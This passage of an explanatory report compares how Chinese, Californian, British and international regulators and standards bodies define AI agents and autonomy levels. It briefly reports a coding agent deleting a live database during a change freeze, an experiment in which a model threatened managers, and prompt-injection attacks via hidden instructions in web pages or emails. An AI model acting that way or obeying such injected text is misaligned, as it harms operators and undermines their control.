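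A separate passage sorts agents by the field they are used in. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant sector regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and apply measures such as filing (registration with the authorities), testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, agents are subject to compliance self-assessment, information reporting, rules set by platforms, and industry self-regulation.

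The passage doesn't list the sensitive sectors. Elsewhere the agencies support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which suggests that these sectors may count as sensitive. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment for agents in finance, the courts and government approvals. The document encourages the use of agents in customer service, so the returns agent is probably lower-risk, though neither group clearly includes it.

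How strictly the coding agent is regulated depends on who uses it. At a software company it does office work, which puts it in the lighter group. If a hospital uses the same agent to maintain the program that schedules operations, the stricter measures may apply, although the agent's capabilities haven't changed. Sorting agents by use makes sense given who is likely to be harmed, but it works less well for the risk that the CAC official described, since an office agent stays in the lighter group even if its permissions include administrator rights to every company file.

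### Legal force and the date of 15 July 2026

The Opinions do not bind companies by themselves. They contain no penalties or start date for duties, and many provisions direct officials to "explore", "study" or "encourage" something. The measures for sensitive sectors must follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator could order a recall only if one of those gave it the power. Xinhua calls the document "guidelines" in English. The closing part describes a programme of work, in which the three agencies undertake to refine supporting policies and make adjustments as they proceed.

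The Interim Measures for the Administration of Artificial Intelligence Anthropomorphic Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. Some commentaries mistakenly give that as the date the Opinions became enforceable. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported in early July that the Interim Measures, which cover humanlike AI, would take effect on the 15th, and 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's digest of July's events, lists them as having come into force.

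ByteDance and Alibaba closed their apps' customised characters because of the new measures, or at least at the same time. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao gave "product adjustment" as the reason. The headlines called the characters "AI agents", so a reader who knew that China had issued a document on agents in May could easily but mistakenly conclude that it was now in force.

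The two texts cover very different systems. The CAC's draft of December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) applied the measures to services that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating in order to interact emotionally with the public. The final version covers sustained emotional interaction and excludes customer service bots and workplace assistants, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The rules that took effect on 15 July therefore cover a virtual girlfriend with no tools, but not the returns agent or the coding agent.

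### Whether binding rules on agents have followed

The nearest thing to a binding rule on agents is an MIIT notice of 6 November 2026 on "agent terminals", meaning phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices that come with an agent installed. It relies on the existing approval that such devices need before they can connect to China's public networks. The ministry wants risk assessments, improved testing and tighter management of agents' permissions and the tasks they carry out, according to the Xinhua report *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026).

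Under the notice, a manufacturer must also prepare a plan, submit it to experts and seek comments before upgrading an agent through an online update. Without this rule, a company could get a phone approved with a modest assistant and add a much more powerful one the following week. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. This gives a say to the companies whose services agents use, which the May document's three classes of decision do not include.

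MIIT's notice applies to devices, so it misses agents that run elsewhere. It covers a phone maker's pre-installed shopping assistant but not a coding agent on a company's server, even if the coding agent can do far more damage. The notice also depends on the meaning of "agent", since an agent terminal is a device with an agent on it. A manufacturer whose assistant only sets alarms and reads out messages will want to know whether it counts as an agent, and would naturally check the five capabilities in the May definition. That definition could therefore gain legal effect without becoming law.

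In July 2026 the CAC published a draft of a wider rule, a revision of the Measures on Internet Information Services, which date from 2000. 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) describes a new part on "intelligent information services", which deals with AI-generated content, its labels and the misuse of algorithms. That part is about information rather than action. Another provision may matter more for agents, because it would require every internet information service to get approval from the telecoms authorities before operating. The law professor Wang Limei told the broadcaster that such services now include agents.

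Older binding rules already apply to some of what agents do. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) for the law firm Han Kun, explains that the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover algorithms used for scheduling and decision-making, as well as those that rank videos or products. However, the rules apply to services that push information to users, so an agent that books a courier without recommending anything may fall outside them. Cullen International, a regulatory research firm, describes China as the first country to regulate AI agents specifically, citing changes to the Cybersecurity Law and binding standards. This is accurate in the sense that binding texts apply to agents, but China has no general statute that defines agents and gives their makers duties.

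Most of the other measures since May are technical or voluntary. In June the market regulator released China's first national standards on connecting agents to one another. One of their seven parts covers identity codes, and Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the aim is a unified identity system for all agents. Such a code could help a regulator find out whose agent issued a suspicious refund. The national cybersecurity standards committee consulted on a practice guide to secure interaction between agents from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

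Companies have also signed two pacts of the kind the Opinions encourage. The first, in July, concerned agents and personal information, and TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) lists Baidu among the firms involved. CAICT led the second, which ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) dates to 4 November. Its twenty founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, promised to improve security and user protection, but also to spread the use of agents in industry.

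A general AI law might eventually settle the definition. China's planning agency said in July that it was speeding up the legislation, according to a digest by 植德律师事务所. Chinese regulators are already acting without a statutory definition of an agent. The same digest reports that they took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI.

### California's SB 1106 and its June definition

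Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1106 in February 2026, and the Senate passed it on 19 May by 39 votes to 0. FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) records the bill's title at the time of that vote. That version would have required companies that trade in personal data to process deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. On 11 June, with the bill in the Assembly, Cabaldon replaced its contents with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence". The Senate therefore never voted on the definition, although the main analysis of it, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), lists the 39–0 result at the top.

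The new bill would have given private companies no new duties. It would have added the term to a statute on AI training data without changing its requirements, and required the state's emergency office to include agentic AI in its recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure. Cabaldon wanted to give later laws a common term so that legislators could treat systems with different powers differently. The exact wording therefore mattered more than the bill's modest effects suggest, because every statute that borrowed a poor definition would repeat its flaws.

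In the June text, agentic AI had to be "stochastic" and capable of three things, alone or together with other agentic AI:

- working towards objectives that are abstract or have several steps, by splitting up the task or delegating parts of it as it goes;
- carrying out actions, for example by running code, using external tools, making purchases or logging in to accounts;
- "egressing the network or shell" of the system or its user.

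A shell is a program that lets a person or another program give commands to a computer. Network egress usually means sending data out of a network, such as from a company's internal computers to the internet. "Egressing" a shell is not a standard expression, and it could mean either breaking out of a restricted environment or running a command that affects another machine. Many cases would depend on which meaning applies.

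The bill also excluded any system that could respond only to direct prompts and had neither network egress nor shell access. This exclusion ruled out almost no additional systems, because a system without such access would already have failed the third condition.

### Three objections and a replacement

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit that works on AI law, was the only organisation to register a position. It offered to support the bill if Cabaldon changed the definition, and the committee's staff set out CAIDP's three objections.

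CAIDP first objected to the word "stochastic", which means that a system's behaviour depends partly on chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. CAIDP argued that the word describes today's language models but not every agent, and that a regulator would have to establish how stochastic a system was before acting. Even with a language model, an engineer can remove most of the randomness by setting it to choose the likeliest word every time. If the shop did this to its returns agent, a lawyer could argue that the agent was no longer agentic AI, although it would still have the same bank details. The definition would also exclude the warehouse planner, which leaves nothing to chance.

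CAIDP's second objection was to requiring all three capabilities, because the definition would miss an agent that carried out tasks and used outside services but could not leave its network. Its third objection was that some items were too narrow or would soon be out of date, especially the condition about leaving the network and the details about purchases and logins.

An incident described in background material from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows why the network condition matters. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, erasing records on more than 1,200 executives. If the database was in the same environment as the agent, the agent did not need to leave any network to delete it. A definition that excluded such an agent would miss the harm that the committee's staff used to explain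 the subject.

CAIDP's replacement removed "stochastic", and its opening words limited the definition to artificial intelligence "with multiple coordinated AI agents". It joined its three conditions with "or", so such a system would qualify if it planned and carried out tasks towards a goal with little or no human intervention, split up or delegated tasks in pursuit of an objective, or acted through external tools for a user.

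Read literally, this definition excludes single agents. It would miss the returns agent, which runs one loop with one model, and a coding agent working alone with full control of a company's servers. The OECD uses "agentic AI" mainly for systems of several agents, and CAIDP may have had that usage in mind. But CAIDP's second objection concerned "an AI system" that acts and uses services, with no mention of several agents, so the exclusion looks unintended.

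The phrase would also be hard to enforce. A harness can send a model one request to "plan the work" and another to "check the work", and engineers would disagree about whether that is one agent or two. CAIDP's proposal does not define "AI agent", so a vendor could choose whichever description kept its product outside the law.

### The staff's case for a broad definition and the July rewrite

The committee's staff called the June definition "neither simple nor broad" and argued that it should be both. They wanted it to be simple because a company's duties and liability may depend on whether it is covered, and companies and courts should not have to analyse technical details to find out. They wanted it to be broad because developers change how they build systems, so a lasting definition should describe what a system does rather than how it does it.

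They also argued that lawmakers can more easily narrow a broad term for a particular purpose, for instance by defining a "covered AI system", than widen a narrow term that other statutes already use. California's definition of artificial intelligence took effect in January 2025, and eighteen months later it appeared in 13 code sections.

That figure is also a reason for caution. If a term spreads so quickly, any mistake in its definition spreads too, and a busy legislature may borrow a broad definition without narrowing it. Still, because the bill mainly called for a risk analysis, the staff had the stronger argument. A broad definition might lead the emergency office to waste some time on a few systems that posed little danger, but a narrow one could keep dangerous agents out of its report.

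The staff's own sample wording covered AI systems "composed of one or more agents" that can split up tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and select, direct or execute actions "autonomously or semi-autonomously". This wording includes systems with a single agent, but it is still circular because it defines agentic AI in terms of agents without saying what an agent is.

The committee adopted different wording supplied by Cabaldon. The version of 2 July, which GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces, covers an AI system that meets three conditions. It can pursue "multistep or abstract goals" by dividing them into tasks independently or delegating them. It adjusts its behaviour according to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". And it can act in the world, for example by running code or buying things. A system must still meet every condition, but leaving a network is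 now only one example of acting in the world. The last example in the list, "operating outside its own", is missing a noun, presumably "network" or "environment".

The four wordings give different answers for the systems that CAIDP's objections and its own proposal bring into question.

| Wording | Returns agent working alone | Single agent confined to a bank's internal network | Single agent that always gives the same output for the same input |
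|---|---|---|---|
| June bill | Yes, if its model is "stochastic" | Probably not | No |
| CAIDP's proposal | No | No | No |
| Staff's sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| July bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The July text would also cover the coding agent that keeps nothing between tasks, because its definition has no condition about memory. With Cabaldon's agreement, the committee also used the definition to add agentic AI to the state's annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. The Department of Technology would have had to describe what decisions each of the state's agentic systems could make or support, and any existing measures to reduce the risks.

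### An assistant that waits for consent

A traveller might ask an assistant on their laptop to arrange a weekend in Porto. The assistant divides the job into flights, a hotel and a restaurant. It can run code, use the traveller's accounts and pay by card, but before each step it shows what it is about to do and waits for the traveller to click "yes". It has every power in the July list, so whether it counts as an agent depends on the words "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent".

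The vendor would argue that the assistant always waits for consent and is therefore not agentic AI. This argument is strongest if the vendor has built the wait into the harness so that nobody can remove it. It is much weaker if the wait is a setting, because the definition begins with what a system "can" do. An assistant with a "don't ask again" button can proceed without consent, even if this traveller never presses it, and a regulator could prove this from the settings menu without any logs.

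A regulator could also argue that the definition covers an assistant that must always wait for permission to act. The bill refers to adjusting behaviour, which can happen before any action. If the first hotel is full, the assistant decides by itself to search another district next, and then asks permission to run the search. On this reading, the traveller's consent to each action does not take the assistant outside the definition, because the assistant had already changed the plan without consent.

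The definition ends by excluding any system that only responds to direct prompts and lacks network egress or shell access. The laptop assistant has that access, so the exclusion doesn't apply to it, but it must still meet the main definition. A regulator might add that the exclusion would have little purpose unless systems with such access normally counted. A court could accept either side's reading.

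The June text had avoided this problem. Its first capability "may include" changing behaviour without consent, so an assistant that always asked for consent could still qualify. Cabaldon's rewrite widened the definition in most respects but made this optional feature a condition. A vendor could have added a consent button and argued that its product fell outside the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis does not comment on the change.

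With the staff's word "semi-autonomously", the definition would have covered an assistant that asks before paying. The Chinese Opinions also cover it, since one of their three classes consists of decisions that need the user's authorisation. Under the Opinions, the assistant is still an agent, and the need for consent only limits what it may do.

### How the bill ended

The Assembly's privacy committee approved SB 1106 by 12 votes to 0 on 1 July. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost the state. On 5 August that committee placed it on the suspense file, a list of costly bills that the committee decides on together at a later hearing. On 13 August the committee held the bill, so it did not go to the full Assembly for a vote. The definition may have played no part in this decision, as nobody had registered opposition to it.

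GovBuddy still listed SB 1106 two days later as waiting for committee approval, but the two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and unfinished bills expired with it. Reviving the proposal would require a new bill. CAIDP had written that SB 1106 would be the first US law, state or federal, to define agentic AI.

Another of Cabaldon's bills, SB 1159, passed both houses, but it does not revive the definition. It concerns who may take part in the business of government, for example by requesting public records. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, "person", "member of the public" and similar terms would not include AI systems, "autonomous agents" or robots. An official handling a records request would therefore not need to decide whether the software that sent it was an agent or some other AI system, because neither would count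 as a person. The Assembly approved the bill by 74 votes to 0 on the same day that SB 1106 stalled, and LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that it went to the governor on 28 August.

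## Agents and levels of autonomy in standards and regulators' guidance

California's legislators tried to define which systems are agents and which are not. Standards bodies and regulators more often ask how autonomous a system is, and several use a scale of levels. Their texts impose no duties on the shop that runs the returns agent, but legislators and companies borrow their vocabulary. That vocabulary is inconsistent. For example, a spam filter is autonomous enough to meet the autonomy requirement in the EU's AI Act, but probably no system on the market counts as autonomous under the main international standard.

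### ISO's definitions and its seven levels

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is a standard from ISO and IEC, worldwide organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. "Automated" means working without human intervention under specified conditions.

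The returns agent meets this definition, but so do a thermostat and the program that buys a share whenever the price falls 2% below its average. The EU definition excludes that program because a person wrote its rules. The standard has no such exclusion, since neither its "AI agent" nor its "AI system" has to infer, learn or plan.

Other standards bodies have reused the wording. oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, from a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, repeats it but then describes a much narrower set of systems, those that use large models to break problems into steps. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) is the British edition of the original standard, which became a European standard in June 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. It does not give firms the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. According to Nannini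 and colleagues, the drafts of the harmonised standards do not use "agent" as a category.

ISO and IEC define autonomy separately. A system is autonomous if it "is capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" and can do so "without external intervention, control or oversight". Any system that operates under such constraints is "heteronomous". The standard sets out seven levels, shown here with examples from the shop.

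| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Nothing by itself; the operator has full control | An employee reads and answers every message |
| 1. Assistance | Assists the operator | Software suggests a reply |
| 2. Partial automation | Runs some sub-functions while someone else stays in control | Software looks up each order and the employee does the rest |
| 3. Conditional automation | Keeps up a specific task while someone stands ready to take over | The agent answers customers while an employee watches |
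| 4. High automation | Performs parts of its mission without intervention | The agent settles claims up to £50 and passes on the rest |
| 5. Full automation | Performs its entire mission without intervention | The agent settles every claim |
| 6. Autonomy | Can change its domain of use or its goals without intervention, control or oversight | The agent gives up returns and starts trading shares |

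An agent that settles every claim for a year with nobody watching only reaches level 5, because level 6 requires it to change its goal or its domain of use. Finding new steps towards the old goal is probably not enough. For example, when the returns agent asks the courier for a delivery photo, it has a new sub-goal, but its goal is still to settle the complaint.

The agent would also have to be free of outside control, but the shop can read the logs, block the agent's access to the payment account or stop paying for the server, even if it never does. Almost every operator has some control of this kind and could truthfully deny that its system is autonomous.

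Nannini and colleagues call level 6 "the domain of science fiction" and use "full autonomy" for level 5 instead. "Science fiction" may be slightly too strong, because agents can stray from their intended use. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, a model with a goal about American industry ended up threatening managers. But it was still pursuing its original goal, and researchers controlled the whole simulation.

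Level 6 is also in tension with the standard's definition of an AI system as one that generates outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". A system that replaced those objectives with its own would become autonomous, but might no longer meet that definition.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", while a note to the ISO/IEC definition refers to "varying levels of automation". The Act requires only some independence from human involvement, so it can cover a product that is accurately described as "not autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989", such as one that issues refunds on its own overnight. A vendor that learned the terms from the standard might wrongly conclude that its product has no autonomy and that the Act doesn't apply.

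### The OECD's two terms

The OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, starts from existing definitions. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources that the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are typically actions. Most also mention autonomy. Many, but not all, mention adaptiveness and influence on the environment, and only four mention data or input.

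*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises the OECD's definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI". An AI agent senses its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy. It works towards specific goals, uses tools as needed, and adjusts when its inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI usually means several such agents that work together, dividing up tasks and pursuing complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

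The returns agent is an AI agent in this vocabulary, but it is not agentic AI. If the shop splits the job among three agents, with one reading complaints, another checking for fraud and the third paying, the result probably is agentic AI, even though customers would notice no difference and the shop would pay out the same money. The distinction is useful to engineers because agents that pass work to one another can also pass on mistakes. It is a poor basis for a legal duty, because a vendor could avoid the duty by merging the three agents into one.

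The OECD also distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which involves forming goals, reasoning over the long term and adapting a strategy. A thermostat has autonomy but not agency. ISO and IEC include forming goals in their definition of autonomy, so a thermostat can be autonomous under the OECD's definition while a much more capable agent is not autonomous under the ISO/IEC standard.

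Inria, a French institute for computing research, also treats coordination among several agents as part of agentic AI (2026). In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) uses IBM's definition of agentic AI as a system that can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision and that consists of AI agents, which IBM calls "machine learning models". That description of agents would not fit European usage, in which an agent is a system and the model is only one of its components.

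### NIST, the GAO and Singapore

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework defines an AI system in words adapted from the OECD and ISO, but does not define an agent separately. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with AI companies on testing and security, described agent systems in a request for public comments on securing them. It said they consist of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools, and that they can plan and take autonomous actions that affect the real world.

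This definition mostly lists components, so an inspector could check most of it without deciding how autonomous a system is. It excludes the warehouse planner, which has no generative model. That may be deliberate, because the request is about security, and the attacks that concern CAISI include instructions hidden in a web page or an email, which a language model may obey but a classical planner would not.

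The GAO treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists properties that make a system "more agentic" but does not state how many of them a system needs, or how much of each, to count as an agent. It refers readers to a 2024 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in which Toner and colleagues describe systems as more agentic when they pursue more complex goals in more complex environments, plan and adapt independently, and act directly. A briefing for Congress doesn't need a threshold, but a regulator would need one to fine anyone for running an agent.

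Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and described it as the first governance template specifically for agents, according to BISI's *Agentic AI*. The voluntary framework treats agentic AI as systems that plan over several steps to reach set objectives, and lists memory and tools among an agent's usual components.

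The Singapore authority then asks companies to consider what an agent can access or do through its tools and permissions separately from how freely it may decide what to do. This improves on a single scale of autonomy, because a higher refund limit lets the shop's agent do more without making it more autonomous or changing its ISO level.

### How British regulators describe agents

Britain has no legal definition of agentic AI, as Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* points out. Three regulatory bodies described agents differently in papers between January and March 2026.

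The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, was first, with a January report that describes agentic AI as generative AI combined with additional tools and new ways of interacting with the world. According to Slaughter and May, a system must combine a large language model with other tools to qualify, and it is "likely" to be able to plan, reason, act and learn. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) adds memory and adaptive decision-making. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the ICO uses "agent" alone more broadly, for software or a system that can carry out processes.

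The ICO's main finding is that how data protection law applies to an agent depends on design choices, such as which databases the agent can open and whether anyone can monitor or stop it. Connecting an agent to databases it doesn't need is a data protection problem at any level of autonomy.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, followed in March. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), it describes agentic AI as tools that achieve goals autonomously by planning, coordinating and taking actions across several services. These tools may also break goals into subtasks, make payments and store memories.

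Whether software fits this description has little effect on a business's liability. The CMA tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". Suppose the returns agent wrongly tells a customer that the law gives no refund for a cracked kettle. The CMA would have to prove what the shop's software told the customer and that this broke consumer law, but not that the software was an agent. It can impose fines of up to 10% of annual global turnover.

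The third body is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which these two regulators work with the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. The DRCF discussion paper mentioned earlier, *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments", and agentic AI as systems of such agents that "behave and interact autonomously to achieve their objectives".

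"Increasingly autonomous" is odd in a definition, since it describes an industry trend rather than a property of one product. The forum's explanation that follows is more useful. It asks whether a service can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. An agent uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting to complete a task of several steps. Looking things up is not enough, because many assistants that are not agents can also search the web.

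The forum does not limit agents to language models and also includes rule-based models and recommender systems. The warehouse planner therefore counts as an AI agent for the forum but not as agentic AI for the ICO, even though the ICO is one of the forum's four members. The forum explains in a footnote that it did not try to agree on a common definition. It had little need for one, because all four regulators hold that existing law already covers agents.

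### Which features each text requires

The table compares these descriptions. "Mentioned" means a text describes a feature as usual or optional. The rows for multi-agent systems also include the features each component agent needs.

| Text and term | Goals | Planning | Tools | Memory | Adaptation | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, AI agent | Required | No | No | No | No | No |
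| OECD, AI agent | Required | No | Mentioned | No | Required | No |
| OECD, agentic AI | Required | Required | Mentioned | No | Required | Required |
| CAISI, agent system | No | Required | Required | No | No | No |
| GAO, agentic AI | Required | Required | No | No | Required | No |
| Singapore, agentic AI | Required | Required | Mentioned | Mentioned | No | No |
| ICO, agentic AI | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required | Mentioned | Mentioned | No |
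| CMA, agentic AI | Required | Required | Required | Mentioned | No | No |
| DRCF, AI agent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | No |
| DRCF, agentic AI | Required | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required |

None of these texts clearly requires memory, which is one of the five capabilities in China's definition. The developer of a coding agent that keeps nothing between tasks might argue that China's definition excludes it, but could not make that argument here. A company that wanted to avoid the label would have a better chance by selling a single agent (see the last column).

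The texts also differ on whether a system that takes instructions one step at a time is an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of definitions and tests, shows that AI companies differ in the same way. OpenAI emphasises that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. An assistant that chooses its own tools but asks before every action fits Anthropic's wording better than OpenAI's.

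### The forum's five levels of autonomy

The DRCF also arranges AI services along a spectrum. The lowest level is the "tool", which does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document. It has no memory and takes no external actions. An "assistant" can plan a few steps and use approved tools, but leaves execution to the user. An "operator" carries out a bounded job from start to finish, such as submitting an expense claim, once the user has authorised it, and can handle routine exceptions.

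A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but a person must approve high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps with a budget limit and a kill switch.

The returns agent is at the operator level. In March 2026 the forum placed most real deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the two highest levels largely theoretical, though such judgements quickly become outdated. According to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*, the four regulators issued a joint statement on 30 October about how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators would work together as use of these agents grows.

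The forum's top level is easier to reach than ISO's, because an autonomous actor may have a kill switch, whereas ISO's autonomy requires freedom from outside control. The forum's labels can also be confused with those of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, whose 2025 paper it cites. They also propose five levels but name each one after the user's role. Their "operator" is a person who directs the agent at the lowest level of autonomy, while the forum's "operator" is a system that does the whole job.

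### A category or a scale

A court must decide whether a business owes a duty, so a law that uses a scale of autonomy must state the level at which each duty begins. A scale has the advantage of allowing several thresholds, for instance one for keeping logs and a higher one for independent testing. Companies seem to like the idea. Firms that spoke to the forum asked for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

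Ranking systems on a single scale is difficult because they differ in several ways at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combine the grades into a profile. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. The share-trading program would score high on autonomy and very low on generality, while a coding agent whose user approves every command would score low on autonomy and high on generality. Which of them is "more of an agent" depends on how much weight each dimension gets, and that depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent.

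*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) contrasts ISO's approach, in which autonomy means the absence of oversight, with a scale of six capabilities. The lowest level is a system that is deterministic, transparent and unable to adapt, and the highest is one that modifies or copies itself. The trading program belongs at the lowest level, even if it trades real money unsupervised all day. The returns agent is harder to place because a language model is usually both opaque and partly random. The level for opaque systems covers only deterministic ones, and every level above it describes a transparent system.

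The OECD's paper has a simpler scale for autonomy of action. As PPC Land describes it, a system with no action autonomy only makes recommendations. A system with low autonomy acts if a person approves, one with medium autonomy acts unless a person steps in, and one with high autonomy acts without human involvement.

These levels are much easier to check than "increasingly autonomous", because they correspond to settings in the harness. But one agent can operate at several levels. For example, the returns agent might pay claims up to £50 on its own but ask an employee about larger ones. A law that used this scale would have to specify whether an agent's highest, lowest or most usual level counts. The highest is probably the best choice, because an unsupervised action can do harm even if most of the agent's actions are supervised. The law would still need a separate test for the size of the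 harm, or it would treat an agent that files emails on its own like one that sells houses on its own.

### Precedents from weapons and cars

The British defence ministry set a very high bar for autonomy in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, which reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry also said that Britain had no armed aircraft of this kind and no intention of developing them.

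The US Department of Defense used a broader definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that circles an area, recognises radar stations from a stored list and attacks them would meet this definition. Britain would have classed the same drone as automated because it does not understand a commander's intent, and so could have bought it without breaking its commitment.

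In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the ministry's definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought the definition limited Britain's part in international talks on autonomous weapons, and asked the government to bring it into line. Ministers declined, but the ministry later abandoned the definition. In December 2023 another Lords committee found that the government had no working definition of autonomous weapons.

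A company could misuse ISO's level 6 in the same way, by promising never to sell an "autonomous" agent in ISO's sense. The promise would not rule out any product the company could currently build.

The scale for automated driving has a sensible threshold, but the manufacturer decides where its own car falls on it. SAE International, an engineering association, defines levels from 0 to 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021) explains that levels 1 and 2 are "driver support" and levels 3 to 5 are "automated driving". At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it throughout.

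California requires permits for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles, and its motor vehicle department applies this requirement to vehicles at Level 3 and above. Companies that test under a permit must report collisions and each time a driver had to take over. Tesla classed its "Full Self-Driving" software as Level 2 because drivers had to keep watching the road. Its customers could therefore use the software on city streets outside the permit system, and Tesla did not have to report when they took over. The department accepted this classification at first. In January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, partly because of videos showing dangerous use, but Tesla continued to class the software as Level 2.

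SAE's levels of driving automation depend on the role that the design assigns to the driver, and SAE International states that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. This makes sense for deciding who should have been watching, but it is less helpful to a regulator who wants to count the cars travelling with nobody watching, because a car stays at the same level when its driver falls asleep.

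A vendor of AI agents could use the same method by calling its product an "assistant" and stating in the manual that the user must review each step. Users may not understand that role. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

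Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" rather than SAE's levels. A vehicle passes if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment rather than a person controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The government, rather than the manufacturer, applies the test before authorising a vehicle.

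Tesla's supervised software would fail this test too, since the driver must monitor it. A manufacturer can still choose to avoid the self-driving classification, and so get the lighter rules for driver assistance, by designing its system for a supervising driver. The difference is that the Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could make people believe it can drive itself when the government has not authorised it to.

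Under a similar test for the returns agent, the regulator would ask whether anyone at the shop watches the refunds closely enough to stop a wrong one, and whether the agent can issue them lawfully if nobody does. It would need evidence of what the employee assigned to watch can see and how long that employee has to react. It would not need to decide whether the agent plans, remembers or sets its own goals.

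## Electronic agents, tools and persons: how older law treats software that acts

Britain's self-driving test depends partly on whether anyone is watching the vehicle. American contract law has used a similar idea since 1999 to decide which programs count as "electronic agents". The definition is meant to keep contracts made by these programs valid and doesn't address whether the programs are safe.

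Suppose a woman in Ohio gives a shopping agent her password for an online store and asks it to buy a kettle for under $40. The agent logs in as her, compares products and places the order while she is asleep. One body of law determines whether she has bought the kettle and another determines who accessed the store's computers, and neither depends much on how the agent works.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

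The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers, completed in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic records or performances, "without review or action by an individual". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 uses almost the same definition but adds "at the time of the action or response", so a program that makes purchases is still an electronic agent under E-SIGN if its owner checks them the next morning.

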